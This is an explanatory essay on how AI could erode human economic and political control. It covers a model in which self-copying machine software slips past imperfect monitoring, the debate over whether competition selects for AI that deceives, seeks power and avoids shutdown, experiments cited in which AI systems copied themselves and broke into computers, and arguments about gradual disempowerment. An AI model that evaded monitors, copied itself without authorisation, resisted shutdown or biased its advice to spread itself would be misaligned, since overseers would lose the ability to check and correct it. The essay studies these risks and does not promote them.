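The model has two inputs: hardware, meaning machines that last for one round of production, and electricity, which stands for whatever natural resource limits the economy. People own all the electricity and all the firms. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it, but the machine's software divides the output between new machines and consumer goods. Ely and Szentes describe the software by a single number, h. A machine first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and then uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods.

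Suppose that H machines and E units of electricity produce

F = 4HE/(H + E),

with E fixed at 1. Count machines and goods in millions, and let each unit of output become either one machine or one consumer good. (This formula relaxes one of the paper's technical conditions, under which the very first machines would have to be almost infinitely productive.)

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
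|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one million machines. More machines would still raise output, but each would add less output than replacing it would use up. At three million, replacing the machines uses up everything they make.

If people controlled the split, competition would lead firms to the efficient row, with one million machines. A machine and a consumer good would each sell for £1. A firm would buy £1 of electricity and make two items, one to replace its worn-out machine.

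### What buyers can see

A copying error might give a thousand machines software that makes 1.1 copies instead of one. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if a small group of altered machines can't outgrow the rest. Whatever multiplies fastest eventually makes up most of the population, much as the most patient savers end up with most of the wealth. Whether the altered machines multiply depends on what buyers know about them.

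If buyers can read the software perfectly, each version can have its own price. If the market values the 1.1 version at nothing, an owner who runs one on £1 of electricity gets 90p of consumer goods and some worthless machines. She loses 10p, so she would do better to leave it unplugged. Ely and Szentes's first theorem is that when software is fully visible, there are efficient equilibria that no variant can invade.

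The theorem shows only that suitable prices exist. If every version sold for £1, the same owner would get 90p of goods and £1.10 of machines, which together equal what an ordinary machine earns. She would have no reason to unplug it, and the variant would spread. So when software is visible, the market can stop the variant from spreading, but it won't necessarily do so.

If buyers can't see the software at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. The million ordinary machines keep replacing themselves while the variants grow by 10% a generation. This is what happens if owners go on running every machine:

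| Generation | Variant machines | Total output | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 2.11 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 2.26 | 0.93 |
| 73 | 1.05 | 2.69 | 0.53 |
| 78 | 1.69 | 2.92 | 0.08 |

For the first 50 generations little seems wrong, because consumption falls by only 2% and output grows. After about 73 generations, the variants match the ordinary machines. Five generations later, consumption has fallen more than 90% from its original level.

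The second theorem is that when software is invisible, the only stable equilibrium is the one with three million machines and no consumer goods. No variant can grow there, because each machine has just enough electricity to make one machine. People still own everything, but it is all worthless because the prices of machines and electricity are both zero.

### Why small deviations escape

In a third case, which Ely and Szentes consider more realistic, buyers can't read the software but can observe roughly what a machine does. Before buying a machine, they see a reading of how many machines its maker produced, with a random error of at most a in either direction. If a is 0.1, an ordinary machine can give any reading from 0.9 to 1.1, so a reading above 1.1 must come from a variant.

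Suppose buyers are as harsh as possible and destroy all the copies that a machine made whenever its reading is too high. On average, a variant that makes h copies then leaves

h × G(1 + a − h)

survivors, where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. At h = 1 this equals one. The paper's Equation 9 gives the rate at which it changes as h rises:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h).

Here g measures how common errors of a given size are. The left-hand term is the gain from making more copies, and the right-hand term is the loss from being caught more often. When h is only just above 1, a variant is caught only if the error is close to its maximum size. Such errors hardly ever happen, so the loss is close to zero while the gain is close to one.

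For example, suppose that errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, until they disappear at 0.1:

| Copies made | Chance of being caught | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |

Doubling the number of extra copies doubles the gain but quadruples the chance of being caught. Buyers therefore eliminate the 1.1 variant, which succeeded when they couldn't see the software, but a variant that makes 1% too many copies survives. The third theorem is that if monitoring is even slightly imperfect, the economy without consumption is again the only stable equilibrium. The first welfare theorem also fails, because machines that behave differently can sell at the same price.

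The proof works only if measurement errors become vanishingly rare near their maximum. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time, and it would shrink by about 4% a generation. Real errors rarely have such a sharp cut-off, so this exception probably matters little in practice.

A more important limitation is that the theorem doesn't specify when the collapse would happen. With the errors in the table, even the best-placed variant gains only about 0.5% a generation, so it would need about 1,400 generations to match the ordinary machines, compared with 73 when software was invisible. If the errors were ten times smaller, it would need about 140,000. In this model, better monitoring can never make the efficient economy completely safe, but it can delay the collapse so long that other things would almost certainly change first.

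### More output and nothing to consume

In the example, total output rises by half while consumption falls to zero. Someone who kept counting each machine at £1 would report strong growth throughout. GDP has a milder form of this weakness. It counts new machines without subtracting the ones that wear out, but statisticians keep updating the prices they use, which would reduce the exaggeration as machines became worthless.

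Net output, unlike GDP, subtracts worn-out machines. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0, as consumption does. Governments publish this measure as net domestic product, though GDP gets far more attention. But net output would reveal the problem late, because it still counts additions to the stock of machines. By generation 60, consumption has fallen by 7% but net output by only 4%. Spotting the problem early would require tracking consumption itself.

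### How much depends on the assumptions

The variant spreads only because its copies inherit its software. If firms installed an approved version on every new machine, the variant would not be copied. They could also check whether two files were identical without understanding either one. The accidental copying errors that Ely and Szentes use to introduce their variants therefore seem easy to stop. But if developers trained new software for each generation of machines, there would be no earlier file to compare it with, and buyers would have to judge it by what it did.

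Firms in the model also have very little control, since they can cut a machine's electricity but can't tell it to make fewer machines. Ely and Szentes consider the power to unplug machines a best case for people, and they expect more sophisticated software to have even more ways to spread. That may be true, but owners would also have more ways to respond. For example, a boot manufacturer whose factory kept making sewing machines would change the settings or switch suppliers.

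The owner might not notice an excess of 1%, though, and if sewing machines sold as well as boots, she might not care. This is the most convincing part of the model. A machine that makes too many copies is just as profitable to run until buyers learn to value those copies less, so the problem can arise without a careless owner or deceptive software.

Buyers in the model also see just one reading, with no records of earlier generations. With such records, they could average out the errors and detect much smaller excesses, as they could with a more accurate meter. They also can't recall a whole line of machines when one turns out to be faulty. Because every machine sells, nobody scraps the surplus. Ely and Szentes write in a footnote that letting owners discard machines for free would complicate the analysis without changing its main results.

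The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the paper as a formal model of claims that people had usually made without one. He suggested three changes to it in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*.

Cowen first suggested dropping constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. Limiting the number of machines through rising production costs would not by itself protect consumption. In the example, the fixed supply of electricity already limits them to three million, and consumption still disappears. If output were 10% lower at every scale, the limit would be 2.6 million, and there would still be nothing left for people. Rising costs would protect consumption only if they affected the variants more than the ordinary machines.

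He also wanted people to have a wider choice of contracts with machines, because in his reading of the draft their only option was to destroy a variant once they had detected it. In fact, buyers can also pay less for suspicious machines. Ely and Szentes use destruction in their proof because it is the worst outcome for a variant. A contract could work if the software adjusted its behaviour to earn rewards, but the machines in the model follow a fixed number.

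Cowen's remaining suggestion was to let variants grow at the expense of other machines rather than people. That might happen if different machines needed different inputs. A variant that used up parts for mining robots would then do less harm to consumers than one that used up parts for ovens. But it would still harm consumers if the mining robots had been supplying the oven makers.

### Does competition breed selfish machines?

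The machines in this model aren't selfish or even intelligent. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the broader argument that competition will produce AI systems that pursue their own interests. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they survive and spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions and that the competition will come from companies and armies.

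In Hendrycks's example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and a few more, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. When an agent has performed well for a year, managers stop checking its work to save money. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be those that deceive people, gain power and avoid being switched off. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete it. A new generation of software might also take minutes, rather than the decades a human generation takes.

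In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient. Whether selection favours selfishness therefore depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select the deadliest AI.

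They also argue that market competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. Security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. AI is hard to understand, but breeders also improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

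This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but a weaker one to Ely and Szentes, whose result holds even if no machine becomes selfish. People stop planting a potato that makes somebody ill, but a machine that makes 1% too many copies harms nobody in particular. Boudry and Friederich's own test of domestication is who controls reproduction. By that test, the machines in the model are only half domesticated, because owners control the electricity but software sets the number of copies.

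The dispute continued in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems capable of evolving may soon appear. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and choose what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that programs evolved without human selection in Tierra, a sealed-off digital world. But he replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine, the most innovative development technique *Evolvable AI* discusses, still depends on human tests. Its AI agents rewrite their own code, but which agents produce offspring depends largely on their scores on coding tasks that people chose. He adds that if many users each select AI for their own purposes, it is less likely to evolve in any single direction, just as dogs have evolved into many breeds.

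That argument works for traits that some people like and others don't, but less well for a tendency to make extra copies. If users don't notice this tendency, it helps a system spread regardless of what they prefer. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make the related objection in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge a system only by its behaviour. Testing may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

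Everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about how close we are to such systems, and Boudry doubts that they would end humanity.

### What would count as copying today

An AI system would behave like Ely and Szentes's machines only if it could influence how many successors it had, its successors inherited that influence, and buyers overlooked that influence. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, similarly want regulators to ask whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop.

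Robots that build robots would be the most literal example. Ely and Szentes also mention using AI to train AI, which already happens. A model that helps train its successor might pass on some of its tendencies. But the developer still decides whether to release the successor, and customers decide how many copies to run. The evolutionary model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) leaves out such organisations, which the paper lists as a limitation.

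An AI system that advised a company on its budget might come closer. If its advice slightly favoured buying more AI, and the company bought more of the same system, that bias would correspond to h. Managers might have trouble telling a biased recommendation from a good one. Researchers could test for this bias by giving such systems budgets for which the best amount of AI spending was already known.

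The best experimental evidence concerns the instructions that companies give to AI agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that received a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

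At first the agents wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent went bankrupt within five rounds. After 25 rounds, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy from 37% to 10%. Successful instructions included "You are a silent calculator". A language model is more likely to get a sum right if it works through it in writing, so selection for short answers also favored agents that made more mistakes. When the market instead fined agents for mistakes and let them write for free, accuracy rose to 94%.

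The agents couldn't have planned this, because nobody told them the rules or how they were doing. Rewording alone doesn't explain the decline either. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs the increase could have been chance.

Selection in a market can therefore ruin a quality that nobody pays for, even when people control the copying. But the researchers, not the agents, did the copying, using rules they had set, and few real customers would keep paying for wrong sums. Pilgrim and colleagues think the danger is greater where customers can't or don't check the work.

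Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They say this ability did not arise through evolution, but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Boudry considers the computer virus the closest existing parallel. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet decades of competition between virus writers and security firms haven't led to catastrophe. But a virus steals the computing time it uses, so the computer's owner wants to remove it, whereas the machines in Ely and Szentes's model spread because their owners are content to keep buying them.

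## Whether these changes add up to a loss of human control over the economy

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines crowd out people's consumption even though nobody chooses that result and no machine is hostile. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole society could lose control of its economy in a similarly undramatic way. Firms, governments and households would each have good reasons to rely on AI a little more, and those that held out would lose to those that didn't. People could eventually lose the power to command resources or influence events, and might never recover it.

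Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to culture and government as well as the economy, and think it could even end in human extinction. The economic part of their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Economies serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI removes that need.
3. Competition punishes firms that keep people in charge.
4. Economic power shapes law and culture, which makes lost influence harder to regain.

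### Why an economy might stop needing people

People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, for example by striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people steer it far more without trying. Nobody who buys a coffee or takes a job in a café means to influence the economy, but every business in the coffee trade has to offer something that people will pay for and work that people will agree to do. We may underrate this influence because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

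The first premise is weaker than it may sound, because being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to work. Slave economies depended on the people they treated worst. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done appalling things while relying on people. They claim only that this reliance limited the harm, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

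The second premise rests on a difference between AI and earlier machines. A calculator took over arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate. AI could take over that judgement too, and people could then lose the jobs and wages that earlier machines left to them.

Competition would then discourage firms from keeping people in charge as a precaution. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, describes a hypothetical company whose share price collapses because its board overruled an AI that had a better strategy. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to software.

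Expecting to be replaced can also make people easier to replace. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that performed like the median participant in coding contests. Its successor beat 85% of participants in 2023. A student who reads this has less reason to learn to code. If many students give up, the same system might beat 95% of the next generation without improving.

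These pressures are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong they are. They support the fourth premise with more familiar evidence, such as the tobacco industry's decades of spending to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Governments can also restrain companies, but nothing guarantees that they will influence companies more than companies influence them.

### Richer people with less influence

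Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people direct a smaller share of the economy, even if they have more than before. If they went from directing 90 of an economy's output of 100 to directing 200 out of 2,000 a generation later, they would have more than twice as much, but their share would have fallen from 90% to 10%. Growth figures would look excellent, but the rest of the output would go into things like vast computing centres whose calculations mean nothing to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or shelter in an economy that still looks rich.

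People's share of spending could fall without leaving them short of essential goods. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that firms might stop maintaining the supply chains behind these goods because serving AI systems pays better. But if people's total spending rose from 90 to 200 while their share fell, they could presumably still support an insulin factory that they supported before. They would be in trouble only if the factory's inputs became much more expensive, for example because richer buyers bid up the price of land. The danger is therefore greatest for goods that use a lot of land, energy or raw materials. Entertainment might become almost free while some people couldn't afford enough food.

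It is less clear how bad relative disempowerment would be. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if everyone lives comfortably, because humanity could no longer decide what most resources are used for. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions might look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems running society well. People might also freely decide to leave the future to AI systems they considered worthy successors. Drifting into such a future would be hard to defend if few people would have chosen it.

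### The objection from ownership

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post by a partly sympathetic critic, objects on economic grounds that humans would still own capital even if wages disappeared. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. They could have AI invest it for them, and firms would make what the owners wanted to buy. The critic expects economic power to become very concentrated, but a few people would still have it.

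This could remain true even if AI systems earned wages. Suppose a copy of an AI system costs £1 an hour to run and its work sells for £5. People would keep adding copies until the price fell to about £1, and then the systems would spend everything they earned on computing and couldn't save. If they did earn more, governments could tax over half of it. A commenter on the post replied that companies also face competition, yet some earn well above their costs and stay ahead for a long time. AI systems might do the same if being large gave them an advantage.

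People as a whole would lose control only if the economy did not produce what owners want. This could happen if AI systems did not serve their owners faithfully, if owners were unable to supervise them, if property were not secure, or if owners failed to stop a contest that harms them all.

### AI systems that serve somebody else

AI systems that schemed to take power would endanger their owners, but that worry is older than gradual disempowerment and separate from it. The critic finds gradual disempowerment most distinctive when AI systems don't seek power but aren't quite faithful to their owners either. That middle state might not last, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work researching the flaw. Those systems would either be faithful enough to help fix it or unfaithful enough to raise the older worry about AI systems taking power.

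The critic nevertheless tries to describe a world in which it lasts. About 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Users prefer systems that flatter them, so developers stop offering ones that tell unwelcome truths. To keep up, an owner eventually has to use AI that spends over 99% of what it produces on its own aims and gives her the rest. The critic concludes that this story is coherent but that changes this large seem unlikely.

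Jan Kulveit's answer in the same discussion doesn't require flawed AI, because it depends on whom the AI would be faithful to. He expects the AI of a company or government to serve that institution, and he thinks the people nominally in charge of a large organisation often serve the organisation more than they direct it. If the American government's AI served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and citizens and officials would resist.

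Companies raise the same problem, because an AI system that was faithful to a company could still harm some of its shareholders. A sole owner would probably notice and change the AI's goals, but in a company with ten million shareholders, most of them saving through pension funds, it is much less clear who could give the new instructions.

### Owners who cannot follow the work

The critic says an owner could compete by letting her AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight. Competition might therefore push her to hand decisions over to them, without giving her a reason to give up the profits. Similarly, shareholders receive dividends even though they rarely know what their companies are doing on a given day.

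Kulveit replied that people can keep an income in name only. Centuries ago, Britain's king had a large say in what taxes were collected and could spend the money. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but he now has almost no say in either. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose power that quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If that is the right comparison, owners would notice AI systems taking over because there would be a fight.

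Supervision matters most when owners can't be sure their AI is faithful, and its cost then becomes crucial. Two groups of owners might start out equally rich. One lets its AI systems run freely, and its wealth grows by 10% a year. The other checks its systems' decisions, and its wealth grows by 8% a year. The careful group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 29% after 50 years and to 14% after a century. If being careful instead cost that group 20% of its wealth once, and it then also grew by 10% a year, its share would stay at 44%.

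Developing a trustworthy AI system might be a one-off expense of this kind, whereas having people approve its decisions would slow a firm down for as long as the approvals continued. The third premise is much more convincing if safety requires human approval. If the careless group's systems turned out to be faithful, most of the wealth would still belong to humans, namely the members of that group.

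### Property that depends on the state

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit, like Mowshowitz, criticises economists for assuming that property is secure. He adds that a property right is often just an entry in a database run by a government or a company, and that many regimes have stopped enforcing such rights for people they disliked.

The critic asked why this would matter more in an economy without wages, since property already depends on the state. The reply was that someone who loses her savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everyone lived on dividends or government payments, they would all be in the pensioner's position.

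Insecure property doesn't by itself take power away from humanity. If a government seizes the machines, the people who run the government control them. Humans would lose control only if those people couldn't direct what they had taken, or if the law recognised AI systems as owners. The critic can't see why competition would lead people to let AI systems own property, but thinks people might do it out of sympathy.

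### Owners who see it coming

A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. The critic finds it hard to believe that they would all lose power without stopping the process. They could ask truthful AI systems for advice, and they could benefit from cooperating because they deal with each other repeatedly. If the process is gradual, they would also have years to react.

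One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that owners might see the danger and accept it anyway. A ruler might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let her AI take over her domain. Rivals who turned down such a deal would fall behind, so they would be under pressure to take it too. Agreeing to stop would also require agreeing on how to divide the benefits, and there is no obviously correct way to do that. Leaders today often choose bad advisers when better ones are available, so they might not listen to truthful AI even if they had it.

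The critic adds that before one country's AI could trust a promise made by another's, it would need to inspect how developers had trained the other system. But neither country would let a rival's AI look at its secrets without inspecting that AI first.

Owners would also have to want to stop, and AI might change what they want. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can change what she wants by coercing or tricking her, but often they only need to point out a consequence or show her something new. The critic replies that people who absorbed harmful ideas would visibly do badly, so others would copy those who were flourishing. That seems likely for obvious harms such as addiction, but it is less likely for an idea that makes its believers richer, such as the belief that handing power to AI is progress.

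The critic's argument is strongest for absolute disempowerment, because hardly anyone would knowingly agree to starve. It is weaker for relative disempowerment, because the people who could stop the process get richer every year as it continues.

### Control by a few people or by nobody

We can tell these two outcomes apart by asking what would happen if the owners changed their minds. Suppose ten people own nearly everything and have been building rockets, but decide they would rather have gardens. They are in control if the economy starts making gardens, and nobody is in control if it goes on making rockets.

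An economy can serve people without anyone in charge, because competition normally makes firms follow their customers. The lack of control becomes troubling if competition still forces every firm to act in particular ways, but those ways don't depend on what any person wants.

Somebody without wages or capital would have no influence whether a few owners controlled the economy or nobody did. But people can appeal to a small group of owners, play them off against each other or hope that a few are generous, whereas there is no one to persuade if nobody is in control. Control by a few could also lead to control by nobody if the owners accepted the hundred-year deal.

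The critic guesses that if developers worked out how to make AI do what people intend, everyone could still lose control, but this would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI. That guess came from a couple of days' work on rough notes. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about how likely the scenarios are. It also lists reasons not to prioritize the problem, including that advanced AI might help people solve it and that there may be no good solutions.

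Kulveit's rule of thumb is to distrust confident forecasts that rely on many assumptions. If ten assumptions each have a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold only 0.6% of the time. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they rarely are. The same reasoning also counts against his own thesis, because four premises with a 60% chance each would all hold only 13% of the time. The thesis seems to merit attention as a way things could go wrong, but nobody has shown that it is the likely outcome.

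### How economic power could become political power

Carvalho worries mainly about control by a few. He describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but disastrous outcome, in which the AI industry and the government become intertwined. The government is afraid of falling behind China and desperate for growth, so it exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It also finances them, protects their secrets and limits their competition. Cheap capital and light regulation then help the companies buy up chip makers, power stations and the firms that use their products.

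They could also raise prices once customers depend on them. In the earlier example, a machinist cost the boot factory £20 an hour and the AI that replaced her cost £16. Once the factory has dismissed its machinists, it might have to pay the equivalent of £25 an hour to recruit and train new ones. A supplier with no rivals could then raise its price to nearly £25, leaving the factory worse off than before it automated.

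These profits could buy political influence in the usual ways, such as donations and lobbying. Carvalho also expects governments to lose income tax just as more people need support. They would then have to ask the AI industry for money, which would give the industry a say in how they spent it. The industry could also punish a company or even a country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a union uses a strike against an employer.

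Much of this depends on AI remaining expensive to develop. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that had apparently needed much less computing than its American rivals. Carvalho accepts that if anyone could run advanced AI cheaply, the leading developers would lose most of their power to threaten others, although companies that built popular services on it might still become dominant.

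Carvalho expects a second danger even if AI is cheap. European elites in the 19th and 20th centuries shared wealth and power partly because riots threatened their safety and strikes stopped their factories. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. If AI did the work, elites would have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income. AI might also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems helped suppress unrest.

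In Carvalho's most extreme example, a family that owns a car factory switches to making robots for its own use. The robots grow the family's food, make its clothes and clean its house. Because the family no longer sells cars, hires anyone or buys anything, the government has no transactions to tax. A family that cut itself off completely would miss out on everything other people invented, so few would probably go that far. But even moving some production into the household would shrink the tax base.

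Kulveit and colleagues point out that fixing the economic problem could worsen the political one. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on employers and more on the government. Today a government that relies on taxpayers has some reason to keep them productive and cooperative, but under this arrangement the payments would give it power over them.

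### The comparison with oil states

Governments funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing example of states that don't depend on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government that doesn't need to tax people can ignore them, and can use its wealth to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

The evidence for a political "resource curse" is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country may be undemocratic for older reasons and depend on oil because it has developed little else. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, in some cases going back to the 19th century. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not promoted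 dictatorship in the long run.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that this was right for most of the period but not for the years after about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and collected the money themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI wealth may depend heavily on who receives it. A country's existing political system also matters, since there is better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it brings down established democracies.

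The Gulf states fit the first premise badly. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, but they have very little political influence. Citizens receive generous benefits even though the economy needs their work much less. The citizens also have little say in government, so their position resembles relative disempowerment.

AI could make a government even less dependent on its people than oil money does. A ruler with oil money still needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of their work too, in which case the ruler would no longer have to buy their loyalty.

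Norway is the standard example of a country that handled oil well. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay income tax, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if its government no longer needed people's work or taxes.

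## Ways to keep production tied to human wants

A government could begin to serve people whose work nobody needs by giving them money. In the earlier example of workers and owners, automation doubled output to 200 while the workers' income fell to 20, and the economy made only 70 of basics. If the government moved 100 from the owners to the workers, the workers would have 120 to spend and the owners 80. Spending on basics would rise to 120, which is what the economy would have made if both groups had kept their old shares of income. Firms would make more basics without being told to, as the second welfare theorem suggests.

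Real taxes cost more than this because people respond to them. Suppose the owners invest less and output reaches only 150, of which the workers still get 60%. The workers would then buy 72 of basics, compared with 16 without the transfer, so a transfer can greatly reduce output and still leave its recipients far better off.

Local production seems to respond when people have more money to spend. Dennis Egger and colleagues reported in 2022 on a charity that gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. Local firms sold more, prices barely rose, and each dollar added roughly $2.50 to the local economy. However, the money came from abroad, and local firms probably had spare capacity.

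In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They spent more on food, housing and transport, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50 a month. Economists normally count the lost work as a cost of cash transfers, but it would matter much less if machines could do that work.

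### What to tax when wages shrink

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that most governments depend heavily on taxing wages, which encourages firms to replace people. Suppose a machinist costs the boot factory £20 an hour, including £3 of payroll tax, and an AI system costs £19. The factory saves £1 an hour by replacing her, but without the tax she would cost £2 less than the AI system.

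In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely first on taxing consumption. If a 25% tax raises the price of boots from £80 to £100, everyone's wages and savings buy 20% less. A constant consumption tax therefore works like a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, and it still taxes owners' wealth when wages have gone.

A tax on income from capital takes nothing from someone who spends her money at once, and takes a larger share the longer she saves it. At a 5% return, £1 grows to about £11.50 in 50 years. If the government takes a fifth of the return each year, it grows to about £7.10, which is 38% less. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore avoid taxing the normal return, the minimum that persuades people to invest, unless consumption taxes could not raise enough revenue.

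A consumption tax would at first collect little from the younger sister, who spends 1% of her fortune a year and puts the rest of her income into machines. A 25% tax would cost her about £2,000 in the first year on a fortune of £1 million. The tax will apply to her savings whenever somebody spends them, but that could take centuries if she leaves them to a slow-spending foundation. The tax could pay for transfers, but it would do little to stop machine makers from getting a growing share of orders.

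Taxing land avoids both problems, because nobody can make less of it. In the valley where workers were left with five of the 100 acres, people spent 120 a year on land. If the land belonged to the owners, a tax equal to half that amount would raise 60, enough to double the workers' income and let them rent ten acres. Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same reasoning to radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly profits. They warn that a government may find it hard to tell a monopoly profit from a fair reward for a risky investment.

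They also consider an economy in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live on what they can tax from it. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose £100 of machines becomes £120 each year after the system's spending on its own purposes. A 20% tax gives people £24 in the first year but shrinks the stock of machines. A 4% tax gives them only £4.80, but the stock keeps growing, and the payments overtake those from the higher tax in the tenth year. Under the simplest assumptions, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. It rises to 11% if people care more about evening out their consumption between lean years now and rich ones later.

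The formula depends on a government that can make the owner of everything pay. Even today's owners are hard to tax, because they can move their profits to another country. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large multinationals' profits at a rate of at least 15%, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from the main rules.

### Shares for every citizen

Supporters hope a public fund can give people an income from machines without an annual fight over taxes. Korinek and Lockwood regard such funds as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little but people still have wages, and if AI takes over most work, the fund grows as wages shrink. The market price of AI companies' shares already reflects the profits investors expect, so a fund that buys at that price makes exceptional gains only if profits exceed those expectations.

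Alaska has run a fund of this kind for half a century. A 1976 amendment to its constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. Legislators may spend the fund's earnings but not the principal. Each year since 1982, nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people created jobs by spending the dividend locally, which would not happen if local firms used only machines. Matthew Berman found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among rural Alaska Natives, although the effect has weakened over time.

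Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund but not the dividend it pays residents. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend like any other spending, so it now competes with schools and roads for money.

It is also small. A fund that paid out 4% a year would need $300,000 per person to give every American $12,000 annually. That comes to about $100 trillion, more than half of all American household wealth.

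Congress created something similar on a smaller scale in July 2025. The federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money must go into funds that track American shares. At 7% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday. These funds generally can't buy the private firms that Trammell and Patel expect to grow fastest.

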